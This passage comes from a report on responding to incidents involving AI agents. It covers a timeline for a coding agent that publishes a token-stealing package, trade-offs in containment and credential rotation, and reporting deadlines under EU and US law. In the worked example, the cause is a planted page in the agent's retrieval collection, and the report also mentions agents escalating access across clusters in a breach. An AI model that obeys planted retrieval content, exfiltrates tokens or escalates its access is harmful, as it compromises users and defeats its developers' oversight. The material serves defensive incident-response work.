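| 20 minutes | Pause the agent's runs and disable its publishing token | The on-call engineer, who has confirmed that the files differ | Another unapproved release, which would mean the source is still unknown |
| 40 minutes | Declare an incident, cut egress from the agent's sandboxes and ask the registry to remove the version | The incident commander, after an analyst confirms that the program sends tokens out | Traffic from a sandbox that should be closed |
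| 2 hours | Copy the agent's memory, files and logs, then end its runs | The security lead, using the launch system's list of active runs | A run that is missing from the list |
| 3 hours | Warn users | The head of legal, on the file's hash and a confirmed description of what it does | Another harmful version, which needs containment and a new warning |
| 6 hours | Send a first report to the EU's AI Office | The head of legal, on the run identifier that ties the release to the model | Nothing, because the developer can add to the report later |
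| 8 hours | Replace exposed credentials | The incident commander, on the list from the logs | Anyone using a new credential without authority, which would mean the path is still open |
| 24 hours | Rebuild the release system and restore the agent | The head of engineering, on matching hashes and the date of the first compromise | An earlier trace of the intruder, which calls for an older copy |
| 30 hours | Test the restored agent in a sealed sandbox | A test lead from another team, on results from the original task | Any repeat of the harmful behaviour |
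| 4 days | Allow a limited restart | A named executive who doesn't run the project, on the full record | Any breach of the limits, which ends the permission |

The engineer pauses the runs before anyone knows whether the agent is the target, the tool or the actor, and the decision to pause doesn't depend on which it is. In the sample responsibility chart from the Coalition for Secure AI, an incident commander makes such decisions. In this example there isn't one for the first 40 minutes, so the on-call engineer needs authority to pause the agent alone.

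The registry removes the package ten minutes after the commander asks. By then, the package has been available for 90 minutes and users have installed it about 900 times. Every further ten minutes would have added about 100 installations. The warning matters as much as the removal, because the developer can't revoke users' tokens. The warning lists the version to look for, when it was available and which credentials to replace.

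The coalition's chart makes the legal and compliance team accountable for external communications, while the communications team does the work. This arrangement is sensible if lawyers are available within the hour. The coalition also recommends preparing approved message templates, which would help here.

After five hours, investigators find that a second run used the same publishing token to change another package, so the response goes back to containment. The commander has the other package removed, and investigators search every run that could have read the token. This takes an hour and raises the number of credentials to replace from 9 to 16. If staff had already replaced the original nine, they would probably have thought the job was finished.

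The more serious setback comes at 30 hours, when the team gives the restored agent its original task 200 times and it adds the harmful program again in three runs. The model, code and memory all match clean copies, so investigators check the documents that the agent searches. They find a page that an outsider planted six weeks ago. It was still there after the restoration because the team had used a three-week-old copy of the collection. The agent was therefore the target of an attack, although it had looked like the actor for the first day.

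A test of 50 runs would have missed the problem 47 per cent of the time. The team removes the page, rebuilds the index and runs the task 3,000 times in separate sandboxes, and the problem does not recur. Its rate on this task is then probably below 1 in 1,000. The team also has other agents try to plant new instructions, because the replay covers only the page the team already knows about.

On Friday the executive lets the agent prepare releases but not publish them, and the permission expires after two weeks. Four days isn't long enough for an independent review, so reviewers receive the logs and the preserved copy of the agent, and the executive waits for their findings before considering whether to let the agent publish again.

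### Stopping or watching

Responders who stop an agent immediately may not find out what else it had reached or who was helping it. Security teams sometimes let a human intruder continue for this reason. But an AI developer loses less by stopping its own agent, because it usually has a transcript of what the agent has done, which the victim of an outside attack rarely has.

Waiting is also riskier with agents. In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), Jeff Brown, one of the research firm's outside experts, notes that the July agents went from one compromised Hugging Face machine to administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours. Gruetzemacher argues that a response should still work when detection and verification are poor. If so, a team shouldn't wait to understand an incident before containing it.

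Stopping first is therefore the better default for a company's own agents. Watching is reasonable if the agent is in a sealed environment or its actions are only simulated. In the package example, an hour of watching with the package still available would have led to 600 more installations.

It makes more sense to watch closely after a repair. Jake Williams, another expert quoted by IANS, calls it "nothing short of negligence" that OpenAI didn't add monitoring to catch further attempts when its security team knew agents were exploiting Artifactory. Negligence is a strong word for a decision that outsiders know little about, but the missing monitoring is hard to defend. IANS recommends that companies define in advance which agent behaviour counts as an incident, and that they isolate the agent and investigate before restoring its access.

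### Preserving evidence or rebuilding quickly

A quick rebuild restores service and removes footholds that nobody has found yet. Staff may also reasonably fear that a compromised machine will infect others while investigators study it. But a rebuild can destroy the only record of how the intruder got in, and the team then has to guess which backup predates the intrusion.

Suppose that copying the evidence adds two hours to a rebuild, and that without the copy there is a one in ten chance of having to repeat a 48-hour response. Copying then takes two hours and saves 4.8 on average. It is worthwhile unless the chance of a repeat is below about 4 per cent, and few teams can be that confident on the first day.

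Staff can mostly avoid the conflict by rebuilding on new machines and keeping the old ones disconnected. This costs more, and a company with thousands of affected servers may be unable to do it for all of them. In that case, it should first copy whatever is in memory, which is lost when a machine stops, followed by logs and an agent's stored notes. Disks from machines that look identical can come last.

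Matsuoka describes a case in which rebuilding too soon could make things worse. If the agents or credentials that caused the damage can also change the backups, restoring from them may bring the compromise back. Staff therefore have to cut off that access before they use the backups.

### Rotating everything or keeping services up

A team that replaces every credential doesn't have to rely on its list, which is often wrong, as Trivy's may have been. But replacing them all at once can cause an outage worse than the intrusion, especially in a hospital or a power grid. Thapa and colleagues point out that operators of critical infrastructure have to keep their systems running continuously, often with old equipment and little time for testing.

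The team should decide how many credentials to replace based on how reliable the logs are. If every run had its own credential and nobody could have altered the logs, replacing only the credentials listed as exposed is fairly safe. If 1,000 runs shared a credential or an intruder had administrator rights over the log server, the team should assume the list is incomplete and replace every credential the intruder could have reached. It can still spread the replacements over several days, starting with the keys that can create other credentials.

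An operator that can't accept any outage can instead restrict what the old credentials can do until it can replace them. For instance, it might limit a token that normally works from anywhere to one known machine. This is less safe than revocation, because an intruder may control that machine.

### Early disclosure or certainty

A company that waits for certainty avoids blaming the wrong party and having to correct its own statements. It also avoids telling other attackers about a vulnerability it hasn't fixed. These are fair reasons to withhold details but weaker reasons to withhold a warning, because users can protect themselves without knowing who attacked them or why.

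Hugging Face couldn't name the attacker in its July announcement, but the announcement was still useful because it advised users to replace their tokens. Salesloft's first notice in 2025 was also early, but it left out the theft, which customers most needed to know about.

A first notice should say what people need to do and which facts the company has confirmed, and can leave the cause for later. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission has made clear that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This may reassure companies that worry an early report will look like a confession, but a customer could still sue over the facts in the report.

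### Reporting deadlines

Four sets of rules give AI companies deadlines for reporting to public authorities.

| Rule | Who reports | Latest time for the first report | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise | 2 August 2026, probably with little effect before December 2027 |
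| EU code of practice | Signatories whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, 15 days for other serious harm | 2 August 2025 for the legal duty behind the code |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |
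| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

The limits in the first row are maximums. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 73* page, as amended in July 2026, the provider must report immediately after it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. Authorities must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report, so a regulator may get involved while the response is still under way.

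Until a provider has informed the authorities, Article 73 also forbids any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Pausing an agent or cutting its network connection probably doesn't count, because neither is an investigation and neither changes the system much. Retraining the model to see whether the behaviour stops probably does. The provider doesn't have to wait for permission, so a short first report is enough. The safest order is to contain the system, copy it, send the report and only then change anything.

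It is unclear when Article 73 applies. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026, and the European Commission's *AI Act Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template serious AI incidents* also gives that month as the expected start. But in July the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus, which amends the Act. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that it moved the main high-risk deadline to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

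According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so it seems to have applied since August. But the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are in the delayed part, and until they apply, it is hard to see which providers Article 73 would bind. A provider whose system is likely to qualify as high-risk would be wise to follow it anyway.

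Even then, Article 73 may not cover many AI-involved security incidents. SpringLex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* reproduces the definition of a serious incident, which includes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. Stolen access tokens don't clearly fit any of these, and a coding agent probably isn't a high-risk system.

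The code of practice fits the package example better. It is voluntary, but it gives developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk a way to meet a binding duty set out in *Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The code's text on the same site lists cyberattacks and the theft of model weights as serious cybersecurity breaches. The developer in the example would have until Saturday to report, and it reports on Monday afternoon.

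The first report under the code must describe the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model and the response. A full root cause analysis can come later. The developer must send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved, which leaves time for an investigation that takes months. It must also keep its records for at least five years.

The code's deadlines start when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. If the code covered the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's five days would have started around 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Slow attribution therefore delays the legal deadline too. The code partly addresses this by covering cases where a developer suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model was involved, and by requiring developers to monitor outside sources such as media reports.

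The American laws probably wouldn't require a report about the package. California's SB 53 mostly covers incidents that involve death, injury or catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. New York's 72 hours is the shortest general deadline of the four, so a company subject to all of them may find it simplest to prepare its first report within three days.

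A developer that builds a system on its own general-purpose model may have only one European office to deal with. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Digital Omnibus puts the AI Office in charge of such systems, and that the office will receive serious incident reports about them. A company that builds an agent on another company's model would normally report to national authorities instead, and would need the model's developer to supply much of the evidence.

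### Does a joined-up response work better?

Most published material on this question is proposals. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends simulated incidents, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose "Time-to-Contain" as a standard measure for agents. These proposals are sensible, but they aren't evidence that teams that follow them do better. Jessica Hebenstreit, also quoted by IANS, complains that even OpenAI's long account of the events of July contains little guidance for other defenders.

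The US government agency CISA held two tabletop exercises on AI incidents in 2024, in which officials and companies talked through an invented case. It used them to write a playbook for sharing information. Such exercises are good for finding cases where two people each thought the other was in charge. They are less useful for checking whether a stop command works, because nobody has to use it.

The evidence for preparation is better in ordinary security. IBM's 2022 survey of data breaches found that breaches cost about $2.66 million less on average at organisations that had a response team and regularly tested their plan than at those that did neither. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, since an organisation that tests its plan is likely to have better security in other ways. It also measures cost, not whether the intruder came back.

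The backup experiment in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* is the closest thing to a controlled test of two measures together, and it shows why restoration needs isolation. But protected backups faced only eight attacks, and eight successes out of eight are consistent with a true success rate as low as 69 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

Matsuoka makes a similar point by calculation. When there are two kinds of agent, an attack can fail to sustain itself within either kind and still grow by passing between them. For example, if each compromised agent compromises an average of 0.6 others of its own kind and 0.5 of the other kind, the total is 1.1, but a team watching only one kind would measure 0.6. In Matsuoka's own example, the overall figure is 1.092, and isolating agents and limiting what they can store lowers it to 0.381. These numbers come from chosen inputs, so they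 illustrate the argument but don't test it.

The failed repairs at Trivy and OpenAI show what can happen when a measure lacks a prerequisite. But these cases are well known because they went wrong, and nobody has counted the teams that worked the same way and had no further trouble.

OpenAI also reacted much faster to its September breach than to the alert of 19 July. By September it had added monitors, clearer escalation rules and authority to pause, so the improvement can't be credited to any one of them. The September breach was also much simpler, involving one model and a configuration error.

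A proper test would stage the same incident for many teams, with half following a coordinated plan and half applying each measure separately. Observers would record the time to containment, the credentials missed and whether the intruder got back in. If the intruder returned in half of the separate responses and a quarter of the coordinated ones, detecting the difference reliably would take about 55 exercises in each group. A single developer is unlikely to run 110 exercises, but several companies could pool their results if they agreed on one scenario and one way of measuring time.
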